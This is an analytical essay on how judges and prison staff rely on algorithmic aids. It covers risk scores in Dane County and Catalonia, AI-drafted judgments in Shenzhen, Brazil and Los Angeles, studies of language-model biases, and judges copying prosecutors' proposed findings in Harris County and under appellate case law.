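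By the formula for disputed cases, the judge gave way in about 19% of disagreements ((75.5 − 69.9) / (100 − 69.9)). Because the sample is small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 6% to 30%. By this measure, the judge was about as easy to sway as the American volunteers who predicted reoffending in Florida, for whom the formula gave about 20%.

Seeing the PSA's recommendation led the judge to agree with it in only about one more case in every eighteen. When the PSA recommended cash bail, seeing the recommendation raised the judge's use of cash bail from 43% to 52%. When it recommended a signature bond, seeing the recommendation lowered the use of cash bail from 15% to 11%. These changes largely cancelled out, so the judge imposed cash bail about as often overall as without the PSA.

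### Why accuracy did not improve

Ben-Michael and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the PSA helped the judge make fewer mistakes. They defined a mistake as giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime, or imposing cash bail on someone who would have done neither. Court records can't show when cash bail was needless, because nobody sees what the person would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*.

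Random assignment can get around this problem. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases with the score and 1,000 without it, and the same unknown number of people in each group would offend if released on a signature bond. Without the score, the judge grants 750 signature bonds, and 150 of those people offend. With it, the judge grants 760 and 155 offend, which is five more mistakes. But the number of people who get a signature bond and do not offend also rises by five, from 600 to 605, so five fewer people face needless cash bail. The total number of mistakes is unknown, but it is the same in both groups.

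In the real trial, seeing the PSA did not significantly change the judge's rate of mistakes. This is compatible with agreement of 70% or more, because most of that agreement would have happened anyway, and the decisions that did change were not necessarily better. The PSA alone would have predicted missed court dates and violent crime less accurately than the judge. It tended to recommend cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble, so following it more closely would not have helped.

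The score appears to have influenced judges even though their decisions did not improve. Their agreement with its recommendations rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, which is unlikely to be chance. If the tool and the judge were equally accurate, the judge could copy every recommendation without changing the error rate. The rise in agreement is therefore the better measure of whether a reference output settles cases, and in Dane County it was small.

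### One judge, every second case

Raji and Liu (2025) note in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that only one judge took part in the trial, so the best-designed study of how judges respond to a risk score describes only that judge's habits.

Raji and Liu also question whether those habits would stay the same if the score appeared in every case. A judge who sees a score in only half of the files may prefer a method that works for all of them, for the sake of consistency. In one of their models, a judge relies on the score only when it appears in more than a certain share of cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows the score in half of the cases will find no effect, but the judge will follow every recommendation once the county adopts the tool in full.

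The Dane County judge did not ignore the PSA completely, but might have relied on it more if it had been in every file. The judge might also have learned from the scored cases how the PSA treats a missed court date, for example, and applied this to cases without scores. That would have raised agreement with the PSA in both groups, and the comparison would have understated the tool's influence.

Raji and Liu model two more reasons for a weak response. Judges may be able to act on only so many high-risk warnings and pay less attention as the number grows, or they may lose trust in a tool after seeing it make mistakes. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%, so either effect is plausible. Sentencing software trained on a court's own past decisions should seem less harsh to that court's judges, who might resist it less.

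These models show how a trial could mislead, but Raji and Liu did not observe judges behaving this way. Researchers could test whether judges do by showing the score to some judges in a quarter of their cases, to others in half, and to others in all of them.

### Which judges override well

An override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were wise. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied this question using data on 62 bail judges who were randomly assigned cases. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's description of the study, some of these judges made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. To find out how, the researchers collected details from the case reports, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's advice. Adding these details improved a statistical model's predictions of the successful judges' decisions but worsened its predictions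 for the others.

The successful judges were less likely to release defendants who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does not predict pretrial misconduct particularly well. Both groups considered information beyond the score, but it was useful only for the successful judges. With 62 judges, the pattern is suggestive at best.

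Whether an override helps also depends on the tool. In Dane County, the judge was more accurate than the PSA. But Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In their simulations, a machine-learning algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. A judge who often overrode that algorithm would probably have made things worse.

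An override also does not prove that the judge reached an independent view. The review cites a 1975 study by Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konečni in which judges said they considered many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on what the prosecutor recommended. A judge like that will override a risk score whenever the prosecutor disagrees with it.

### Catalonia's 3.2%

The Catalan figure concerns RisCanvi, the tool that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, hurt themselves, be violent in prison or break the terms of their leave. Prison professionals had contradicted the algorithm in only 3.2% of its 89,638 uses since 2009, or about 2,900 times, according to Telos, a magazine of the Fundación Telefónica, which cites the newspaper La Vanguardia.

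According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, these professionals are about 750 psychologists, criminologists, social workers and educators who use RisCanvi daily. They interview prisoners, usually every six months, and enter the answers. About a hundred of them also act as "validators", who check whether the resulting risk level fits the information entered. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' result matches the algorithm's in at least 95% of cases. This is close to La Vanguardia's figure, which probably describes the same step.

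If so, the officials were agreeing with a label of low, medium or high risk. Camps says that a high rating does not rule out leave and a low one does not guarantee it. *Las Juntas de Tratamiento en prisión* (2025) describes how boards inside the prisons make thousands of decisions each year, including on leave and classification. A judge considering parole typically receives a report that includes RisCanvi's conclusions, according to *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024). The 3.2% does not measure how often the boards or the judges went against the tool.

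It isn't clear what La Vanguardia counted, either. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit based on the prison service's data, found 220,672 RisCanvi assessments between 2010 and 2021, more than twice the newspaper's total. Gemma Galdon Clavell, who heads the auditing company Eticas, told Desmarais there was "no inside data" on how people handle the tool's suggestions.

High agreement is also easy to reach with this tool. Dribia found that most assessments come out as low risk, so an official who expected low risk from nearly everyone would agree with most of them. Staff can also influence the result before there is anything to contradict. For violence inside prison, the short version of RisCanvi adds points as follows:

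- 3 for a history of violence
- 3 for past misconduct in prison
- 3 for a drug or alcohol problem
- 2 for a lack of money

The tool subtracts 3 points if the prisoner has already been convicted, and a total of 5 means high risk. In Dribia's example, a convicted man with a history of violence and no money scores 2, which is low. If the interviewer decides that he also drinks too much, he scores 5. An official who thinks he is dangerous can therefore get a high rating by ticking one more box, and the records will show that the official agreed with the tool.

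An experiment suggests that such professionals do respond to the algorithm. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024), participants predicted violent reoffending from RisCanvi's factors, then saw the prediction of an improved version of the tool. Domain experts, most of them recruited through the Catalan justice department, revised their answers in 37% of cases, compared with about 26% for members of the public and 13% for data scientists. The revised predictions were generally more accurate. Many of the revisions may have been slight, because participants answered on a finer scale than low, medium and high. People who already agreed with the tool 97% of the time would otherwise have had little reason to revise so often.

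Fear of blame may also discourage disagreement. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that an official who contradicts RisCanvi has to justify the decision in detail and will take all the blame if the prisoner reoffends, while one who follows it can blame the protocol. Chinese judges who depart from a recommended sentence are in a similar position. But Martínez Cristóbal offers little direct evidence that Catalan staff behave this way. His claim that workers accept 70% to 90% of algorithmic recommendations covers public and private workplaces in general, and he credits it to a source called Vorlux AI.

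Even with these doubts, agreement of around 97% is a warning sign, because the tool makes many mistakes. Dribia found that the full version gave a low or medium rating to 72% of the prisoners who later committed a violent crime, and a high rating to 10% of those who did not. At those rates, it misclassifies roughly one prisoner in seven. Staff can't foresee every mistake, but if they often had important information that RisCanvi lacked, they should disagree with it more than once in thirty cases.

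Castillo Ocaranza, one of the researchers behind the experiment, calls RisCanvi the "centerpiece" of the process that leads to a parole petition. A judge who defers to the staff may therefore be deferring to the algorithm indirectly, much as a Chinese judge may do by adopting a prosecutor's recommendation. The consequences for prisoners are not always harsh, as Castillo Ocaranza says RisCanvi tends to be more lenient than human experts.

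### How far the review's conclusion reaches

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. Their broadest evidence on effects is a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, which found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. If half of defendants would be locked up without a risk tool, that ratio implies about 39% would be with one. The review calls the reduction small, but a fall of 11 percentage points would matter to many people.

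This figure may be wrong. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen's team rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. For example, if a court adopts a tool as part of a wider effort to jail fewer people, researchers who simply compare the years before and after will credit the tool with the whole change.

The review cites frequent overrides, the Dane County result and the declining influence of Virginia's scores as evidence on over-reliance. These are good reasons to reject the idea that American judges copy whatever a risk tool recommends. They are weaker evidence against partial influence, because a choice between two kinds of bail hides small shifts that would show up in the length of a prison term.

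The review is also narrower than its title suggests. It mostly covers American studies in English and is not presented as exhaustive. It cites the Maryland research by Bushway and colleagues, in which judges followed mistaken sentencing recommendations, as evidence of anchoring in human judgment rather than of how judges use a decision aid. That is reasonable, since people filled in Maryland's worksheets, but it means the review's conclusion about over-reliance does not draw on the most relevant field evidence on recommended sentences.

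That conclusion probably applies only partly to recommended sentences. In the Malaysian pilot, judges reportedly followed the program in only a third of the cases analysed, which suggests that they often depart from recommended sentences too. But a judge has an obvious reason to disagree with a risk score, because it covers only one of the things that matter in sentencing. Virginia's judges could accept that a young man was likely to reoffend and still think he deserved less punishment. If a recommended sentence already includes a discount for youth, the judge has to argue that the discount was too small, which is harder than pointing to something the program left out.

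The review offers almost no guidance on draft judgments, because it excludes studies of document generation and none of the field studies it covers gave judges a text to sign. The Dane County judge could reject the PSA's recommendation by choosing the other kind of bond, whereas a judge who disagrees with the outcome of a finished draft also has to replace the reasons for it, or ask someone else to.

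## Draft judgments: how they are generated and who makes each choice

Before a system can write in a draft judgment that a claim succeeds, it has to determine which facts matter, what the parties disagree about and which law applies. A judge who decides the outcome herself may still leave most of those choices to the software.

### From the case file to the order

The courts of Shenzhen, in southern China, have the best-documented drafting system. They built it in 2024, and it now covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal litigation (Zheng, 2026, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*). The system analyses the facts, identifies the key issues, finds precedents and similar judgments, and writes the reasoning for a judgment, according to Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*.

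Suppose a woman in Shenzhen lends a friend 200,000 yuan for two years and sues when he fails to repay it. Their contract sets interest at 6% a year, but a later text message mentions 12%. The friend says he has already repaid 50,000 yuan in cash and produces a receipt. If the judge sets the outcome and the software does the rest, the choices could fall like this:

| Step | What somebody has to choose | Who chooses | Can the judge see the alternatives? |
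|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | What the blurred receipt says | Software | Yes, by opening the receipt |
| Listing the issues | Whether the interest rate is in dispute | Software, then the judge | Only by noticing what the list omits |
| Summarising the facts | "He repaid 50,000" or "he says he repaid 50,000" | Software, then the judge | Yes, by checking the evidence |
| Retrieving the law | Which similar cases to show | Software, within a database the courts select | Only by running another search |
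| Writing the reasons | Which arguments to answer and which to skip | Software, then the judge | Rarely, since the draft argues one way |
| Setting the order | How much the friend must pay | The judge | Yes |

The judge's control over the order is less useful if an earlier step goes wrong. Two years' interest comes to 24,000 yuan at 6% and 48,000 at 12%. If the contract rate of 6% applies and the friend did repay 50,000, he owes 174,000 (ignoring any effect of the repayment on the interest). If the software uses 12% and misses the repayment, he appears to owe 248,000. The judge could then agree with every sentence of the draft and order him to pay 74,000 yuan too much.

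The list of issues can also help a judge avoid such a mistake. Fu Luqi, a senior judge in Shenzhen, told Xinhua that in one complex case the system had found inconsistencies in the loan agreements and interest rates. She asked about them at the trial, and a long dispute ended after a single hearing. A judge can easily check a warning like that because it points to particular documents, but noticing an issue missing from the list is much harder because the judge has to think of it unprompted.

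Legal research has the same weakness on a larger scale. The Supreme People's Court's language model, Faxin, draws its training data from four judicial databases. One of them holds almost 160 million decisions, according to the University of Cologne (2026). A judge can read perhaps five or ten similar cases before a hearing, so the ranking rule that picks them matters a great deal. She can search again, but she first needs a reason to distrust the results she has.

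*JuDGE* (Su, Yue and colleagues, 2025) is a standard test for programs that write Chinese criminal judgments, built from 2,505 real cases. The program must write the whole judgment from a description of the facts, including the reasons and the prison term. In these cases the facts averaged 652 Chinese characters and the reasons only 282, so a judge who checks only the reasoning skips the longer part.

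Models did poorly on the test without help. They did better when the researchers trained them on similar cases or let them search past judgments and statutes, but they still had considerable room for improvement. These results date from early 2025, and newer models may do better. Even a perfect score would not show that a model can establish disputed facts, the hardest part of a contested case, because Su and colleagues took the facts from finished judgments. In the loan case, that would mean telling the model whether the friend had repaid the 50,000 yuan.

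A draft judgment's order can also contradict its reasons. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, asked language models to analyse appeals and name the winner on the last line. Occasionally, a model named the party its own analysis had found against. A judge who reads the whole draft should notice this, but might miss it by skipping to the end.

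### Deciding first in Shenzhen

Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied a Shenzhen court that systematically used a language model to write its opinions, arguably the first court in the world to do so. Their case study found a regular sequence in which the judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons into the final judgment. In this procedure, *outcome-first drafting*, the judge enters the result before the system writes the reasons. In the loan case, the judge would enter 174,000 yuan and the model would write a justification for that sum.

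Liu and Li expect this pattern to last however good the technology becomes, because judges, not machines, are ultimately accountable for judgments. Zhao Juhua, president of the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, told Xinhua that "judicial responsibility rests with the human judge". According to SRIBD's *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*, guidelines that his court issued with two research institutes forbid courts to delegate decisions to software agents.

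Accountability is a good reason to expect that judges will keep signing judgments, but a weaker reason to expect that they will keep reaching their own decisions before seeing the software's. A judge can be fully responsible for an outcome that software proposed, just as she is for one that a clerk proposed. If she expects more blame for departing from the software than for following it, accountability could even lead her to ask for the software's answer before forming her own.

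The American Arbitration Association, a private body that settles disputes outside court, already runs a service in which the AI goes first. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, quotes the association's chief technology officer, who says the purpose is to "let the AI lead" while a human reviews and validates the output. Courts may not follow, because arbitration depends on the parties' agreement, but the example shows that a human can remain responsible without deciding first.

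In Shenzhen, the judge enters a result before the model writes the reasons, so the draft can't propose an outcome. But the system can still influence her decision, because it can supply issues and similar cases during the hearing, before she has decided anything. If courts awarded 12% interest in four of the five cases on her screen, that figure may affect the result she enters.

The system has also changed since Liu and Li described it. By 2026 it had assisted in more than 600,000 cases and had a "multi-agent" design, in which several programs share a task. When one program works from another's summary, a judge has to check more steps to trace a mistake. There appears to be no comparable study of the newer version, so it is unclear whether judges still decide first.

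Liu and Li worry that the sequence could amplify a judge's errors by reinforcing what she already believes. Suppose the judge in the loan case has a hunch that the friend is lying about the cash. She enters a result that ignores the repayment and gets back a fluent page on why his story is implausible. She now feels surer, although the page contains no new evidence. Liu and Li base this prediction on research in the behavioural sciences, but their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence, so the danger is plausible but unconfirmed.

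When a judge enters a result and the system generates reasons for it, those reasons could keep her from reconsidering. The usual measures would miss this effect because they track how far advice moves a judge from her first view, as in anchoring. The weight on advice is undefined here because the draft supports the result she had already entered. A perfect match between draft and judgment would show only that she had not changed her mind.

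### Whether writing the reasons is a check

Supporters of outcome-first drafting point out that the judge still decides the outcome. Critics answer that writing the reasons is part of deciding. American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they tried to justify their conclusion and couldn't. The judge in the loan case might try to explain why the receipt is unreliable, find nothing in the file to support that, and change her mind. If she instead gives a model the result "no repayment", it can write a passable paragraph about the blurred date, and she may never find out that her reason was weak.

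Language models can argue either side of a case. Suttle and Lillis had four models write arguments for each side of fifteen real appeals, 1,200 arguments in all. They chose appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, so both sides already had respectable arguments, and the experiment doesn't show that a model could write convincing reasons for a hopeless result. But the discipline of writing reasons should matter most in close cases, where a model can most easily supply reasons for whatever result the judge enters.

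The usual reply is that judges already decide before they write. In Su and colleagues' description of ordinary practice, a judge assembles the law and the facts, reaches a conclusion and then drafts the document. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises a lecture in which Eric Posner, a law professor there, describes a gap between how judges publicly justify decisions and how they actually make them. If written reasons are mostly an afterthought, little is lost by having software write them. Many judges already tell a clerk the result and ask for a draft.

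The reply is correct about the order, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a judge can still change a conclusion while writing the reasons. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. Suppose a judge's first conclusion is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and the judge catches 3 of those errors while writing the reasons, leaving 7 wrong judgments. If the reasons are generated instead and the judge catches none of the errors, all 10 remain, even though a human decided every case.

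The time saved could reverse that result. Newsgd reports that Shenzhen's system cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to less than five minutes. If the judge spent the saved time on the evidence, and so reached wrong first conclusions in only five cases, outcome-first drafting would leave five wrong judgments instead of seven. If she spent it on more cases, nothing would replace the lost check.

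A human clerk can also tell the judge that the reasons don't support her result. A court could build in a similar check by requiring the software to give the strongest objection to the judge's result, or a second draft for the opposite result. In the loan case, one draft would accept the receipt and the other would reject it, and the judge could see which had better support in the file. Reading both drafts would use up some of the time saved. Accounts of the Shenzhen system don't mention such a step.

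Zhao says the system keeps the whole process traceable. If its records include the result a judge first enters, the court could count how often judges change that result after reading the generated reasons. It could also have judges write their own reasons in a random sample of cases and compare how often they change the result there. A much lower rate of change with generated reasons would support the critics, although some of the changes might be for the worse.

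### Drafts that propose the outcome

A 2025 rule of Brazil's National Council of Justice bars judges from asking generative AI what they should decide but allows them to use it to help with drafting. The distinction is clear when a judge enters the result and asks for help with the wording. But a system that receives a whole case file without a result must either pick one or leave the result blank in the draft.

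Ferrari and colleagues do not say whether a judge in Rio de Janeiro must enter a result when requesting a draft from ASSIS. If that field is optional, a judge who leaves it blank could be asking the software for a decision as well as a draft.

The aims of Brazil's other tools could also favour particular outcomes. ChatJT, which developers trained on rulings from labour courts at every level, is meant to help labour judges follow prevailing precedents. The Superior Court of Justice wants Logos to make decisions faster and more uniform, especially in repetitive cases. Uniformity makes sense when thousands of workers bring the same claim about the same overtime clause. It is riskier for a worker whose contract has a different clause, because a draft that follows the common pattern will look normal.

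In Los Angeles, the draft can come before the judge has taken a position. In February 2026 the county's Superior Court began testing Learned Hand, a commercial tool that combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, six judges and their research attorneys use it mainly to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings in civil cases. California judges can issue these provisional decisions before a hearing so that the lawyers know what they have to argue against.

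The tool can also imitate the judge. According to a description quoted in Briefly's *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, it uses samples of a judge's writing style "to help reach conclusions" as well as to draft. Matching the style saves editing, but it may also make the judge less likely to question the draft. When a clerk writes the draft, the judge often notices an unfamiliar phrase and asks herself whether she agrees with it. The court's spokesman says the assistance does not replace the judge's independent role.

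One Los Angeles judge feared that courts would use such a draft "as a reference point and then get stuck to that initial analysis", which is a good description of anchoring. The judge was talking about petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge convictions or sentences they believe racial bias influenced. Two senior colleagues had told judges that the tool might one day draft tentative decisions on those petitions. The company and the court's executive officer deny planning this, though the contract allows it.

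In California, lawyers can challenge a tentative ruling before it becomes final, a check that Shenzhen's sequence lacks. But they may not know that software helped write the ruling. The court's policy requires disclosure only when generative AI wrote the entire document, so a judge who changes one paragraph doesn't have to disclose that AI was used.

A spokesperson told the news organisation CalMatters that the court tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, not on live cases, although the contract permits live use. Because the judges ruled on those motions without seeing a draft, the court could use them to measure how often the tool and the judges independently reach the same result. If the tool later drafted rulings in live cases and agreement rose, say from 80% to 95%, the court would have evidence that judges were deferring to the drafts.

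### The model's own leanings

When a draft includes an outcome, that outcome can reflect tendencies of the language model that nobody chose. Researchers have tested several models for such tendencies, but not the complete systems that courts use.

A model may tend to follow precedent closely. *Judge AI* gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had considered in an earlier experiment. Both experiments varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent influenced GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy for the defendant did not, the opposite of the result for the judges.

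In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) also report that they could not get GPT-4o to give weight to sympathetic facts, even when they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. Its responses acknowledged those facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Whether that is a fault depends on the case. In a war crimes appeal on a point of law, many people would want sympathy to play no part. In sentencing, the law often requires judges to consider hardship or remorse, so the model might give those facts more weight there.

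GPT-4o is now an old model, but in his April 2026 lecture Posner said that the pattern had held in further experiments. In one, about which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute, AI models applied the choice-of-law rules without error, unlike the human judges. The published account doesn't name the models. Posner also warned that the reasons an AI gives may not be what produced its decision. If so, a judge who finds the reasons sound has checked an argument for the outcome, but not how the model reached it.

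The quality of the lawyers also influences a draft judgment. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 model set-ups as judges, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen. The set-ups judged fifteen appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models of differing ability acted as advocates, with sides assigned at random, so each advocate should have won about half the time if only the underlying case mattered.

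The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on which model judged. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won roughly 66% to 79% of the time with large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as judges, and about 90% with one of DeepSeek's models. Some of this advantage is legitimate, since a better advocate may raise a point the other missed. But when the researchers gave every advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case, the average advantage changed by no more than about 1.5 percentage points with the large Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models as judges. This suggests that presentation mattered as well as content.

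Suttle acknowledges that the experiment can't show whether human judges are harder to persuade than the models, because it had no human comparison. A model that is hard to persuade is not necessarily a good one. Suttle and Lillis found signs that some models seemed hard to persuade because they couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones. The study did not cover the newer models that the developers have since released.

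The order of the evidence can affect how a model rates guilt. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases and asked for a guilt rating from 1 to 10. Both models gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last, as Polish lawyers and laypeople had in an earlier experiment. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2.

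Bessis and colleagues also asked the models for a provisional rating halfway through some of the cases. Giving this rating raised GPT-4o's final ratings whichever evidence came first, but raised GPT-5.2's only when the incriminating evidence came last. A drafting system that assesses the prosecution's evidence before processing the defence's would include a similar step.

Changing the instructions did not remove the order effect. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully only reduced it, and telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased it by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. The models had to answer with only a number, so a system that writes out its reasons might behave differently. The study did not include OpenAI's later models.

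The most recent test repeats the German dice experiment with Jev, a model that returns scores and probabilities instead of text. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) described a shoplifting case to version 1.13.0, beginning with an irrelevant line that gave the sum of two dice. They collected 500 responses for each sum in early October 2026. The average implied sentence was 6.25 months after a three and 6.55 months after a nine.

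The difference is about nine days, compared with two and a half months among the German lawyers. The dice had a weight of 0.05 in Jev's sentences and 0.42 in the lawyers'. The comparison somewhat favors Jev, because the lawyers rolled the dice themselves and had to consider the result as a possible sentence. Jev couldn't write a judgment, but a court could use a model of this kind to supply the length of the sentence in one. The model would be less prone to this particular error than the lawyers were.

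These results don't translate directly to a product like Learned Hand, which combines several models and adds samples of the judge's writing. Its founder, Shlomo Klapper, doesn't claim that it is free of bias, but he argues that "we can test it". He is right that software is easier to test than people, because a tester can give the program the same file again with the evidence in reverse order, while a judge would remember the first reading. The company says it tests for bias and accuracy, but it has not published the results.

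## Signing a text that someone else wrote

Judges signed other people's drafts long before software could write them. Law clerks draft opinions, and judges in many American state courts rely on lawyers to prepare their orders, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) notes. A lawyer's proposed order, like a draft judgment from software, can already contain the result, the facts and the reasons. Court archives often hold both the draft and the signed version, so researchers can compare them word for word.

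### Prosecutors' drafts in Harris County

Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, accounts for a disproportionate share of American executions. A prisoner sentenced to death there can challenge the conviction or sentence through a *habeas corpus* application, arguing, for example, that his lawyer never looked for evidence of an intellectual disability. A judge in the court that convicted him resolves the disputed facts and recommends whether the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, should grant relief. Each side must first submit a numbered list of proposed findings, which can run to more than a hundred items.

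Steiker, Marcus and Posel, in *The Problem of “Rubber-Stamping” in State Capital Habeas Proceedings*, compared the prosecutors' proposals with what the judges signed. They found complete records for 191 sets of findings since 1995 in which prosecutors opposed relief.

| What the judge did | Sets of findings |
|---|---|
| Denied relief, signing the prosecutors' document with "proposed" still in the heading | 167 |
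| Denied relief, changing only such things as the title or the order of the findings | 16 |
| Denied relief in original work | 2 |
| Recommended relief | 6 |

The judges adopted everything the prosecutors proposed in 183 of 191 sets of findings and conclusions, or 96%. They adopted 20,261 of the 21,275 individual items word for word. Steiker and colleagues could establish the full record of 40 judges, 34 of whom had never rejected or reworded an item.

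These prosecutors may have been right in most cases, and that could explain why the judges reached the same result, but not why the wording is identical. Two people who separately conclude that a claim fails will not write the same hundred findings in the same words. The identical wording shows that the judges did not write the findings, though a judge could still have studied the file and then decided that the prosecutors had put it well.

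The dates make that hard to believe in some cases. One judge signed 169 findings on the day prosecutors filed them, although the record included a four-day hearing. Another judge signed the prosecutors' findings in a case that was not hers, ten days before the prisoner's lawyers submitted theirs. The judge in charge later signed an identical copy, and the first judge withdrew hers as "signed in error".

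Judges also signed drafts that contained mistakes. In Anthony Medina's case, the prosecutor's draft misspelled the name of one of his trial lawyers, Millin, as "Mullin". A sworn statement from the lead defence lawyer, who had worked with Millin before, made the same mistake. Steiker and colleagues conclude that the prosecutor had written the statement too. The judge signed all 254 findings without correcting the name. Marcus represents Medina in federal court, so he isn't a neutral observer of that case, but anyone can check the spelling.

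Steven Butler's case comes closest to a test of whether weaker evidence would change what a judge signs. The trial court rejected his claim of intellectual disability, relying largely on a psychologist, George Denkowski. Denkowski later agreed with the state to stop assessing death-row prisoners for intellectual disability, and the Court of Criminal Appeals sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider. Prosecutors submitted revised findings that mostly just deleted the word "credible" before mentions of Denkowski's affidavit. The judge signed them unchanged, again rejecting Butler's claim even though the main evidence had lost much of its value. Other evidence might have supported that result, but the court held no new hearing to find out.

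Some of the findings did not hold up. Martin Draughon said that he had fired above a crowd while fleeing a robbery and had not meant to hit anyone. His lawyers offered an expert's statement that the fatal bullet showed signs of a ricochet. The judge decided that no hearing was necessary and signed the prosecutors' findings against him. Draughon later won relief in federal court.

These judges also had a second draft, because the law requires the prisoner's lawyers to submit findings too. Steiker and colleagues could confirm only three contested cases in which a judge adopted the prisoner's version. This weakens the case for having software give judges one draft for each outcome. Two drafts help only if the judge reads both, and a judge who already expects to deny relief can sign the draft that denies it without reading the other.

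The 96% figure doesn't carry over to software. Harris County's judges were reviewing convictions from their own courts, and at least one had come to the bench from the prosecutors' office and later returned to it. A drafting program has no stake in winning, so a judge has one less reason to distrust it. The study does establish that a duty to make written findings did not ensure that judges wrote them, even in capital cases. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, Alabama's courts also adopted an 89-page order from the state attorney general's office in Doyle Hamm's capital case, one business day after receiving it and with the word "proposed" still in the title.

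### What appeal courts accept as proof

Appeal courts have dealt with copied reasons for decades. They nearly always deplore the practice, and then usually let the judgment stand.

The leading American case involved something close to outcome-first drafting, except that a lawyer, not a language model, wrote the draft. Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher, sued Bessemer City in North Carolina after it hired a 24-year-old man to run its recreation programmes. After a two-day trial, the judge issued a short memorandum finding that the city had rejected her because she was a woman, and asked her lawyer to write more detailed findings along the same lines. The city submitted objections, and the judge then issued findings that differed considerably from the lawyer's draft.

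A federal appeal court distrusted a trial judge's findings because the winning side's lawyer had drafted them, and it overturned them. The U.S. Supreme Court restored them in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985). The justices criticised verbatim copying but held that even copied findings are the trial court's own. An appeal court may therefore reverse them only if they are "clearly erroneous", meaning that it is firmly convinced the judge made a mistake. The justices also saw good evidence that the judge had made the decision, because the judge's memorandum set out the essential findings before the lawyer wrote anything, the losing side was able to respond, and the final text differed from the lawyer's draft.

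Other rulings, many collected in LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), show what happens when some of that evidence is missing. In 1983 Maine's highest court threw out a judgment because the judge had asked the winning lawyer to draft the findings without explaining why his side had won. The trial evidence was long and partly contradictory, and the lawyer could only guess at the judge's reasons. Similarly, if a judge enters "the friend owes 174,000 yuan" into a drafting program with no explanation, the reasons in the draft may not be the judge's own.

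A judge's edits to a draft can show that she read it without showing that she considered a different result. In *Andre v. Bendix*, also from 1985, a federal judge had copied about 54 of the 55 pages of the winner's brief, including the typing errors. The winner pointed to 94 changes. The appeal court accepted that these proved the judge had read the brief, but still held that the findings were inadequate. The same reasoning would apply to a record of 94 edits to a software draft.

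The U.S. Supreme Court has not settled what should happen when a judge may have signed a text without reading it. In *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010), a Georgia judge had adopted an order written by the state's lawyers that discussed statements by someone who never testified. The justices said they had never ruled on copied findings that contained signs the judge had not read them, and sent the case back to the lower courts.

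Canada's Supreme Court presumes that judges have done their job. In *Cojocaru* (2013), a suit against a hospital in British Columbia, the trial judge had written only 47 of 368 paragraphs in his own words and taken most of the rest from the plaintiffs' submissions. The province's appeal court ordered a new trial, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. According to the extracts in Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn’t Wrong of Itself* (2013), the losing party must produce strong evidence that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that the judge never considered the issues. Copying without credit is not enough, because a judge can credit a source without having thought about it. The court considered a decision issued before an important submission had arrived to be a better example of such evidence. Some of the Harris County findings would fit that description.

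York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) called the outcome "hardly surprising" at a time when judges are short of time and resources. The Supreme Court did, however, find serious errors in the trial judgment and upheld it against only one of the defendants. An appeal over the substance of copied reasons can therefore succeed even when a complaint about the copying fails.

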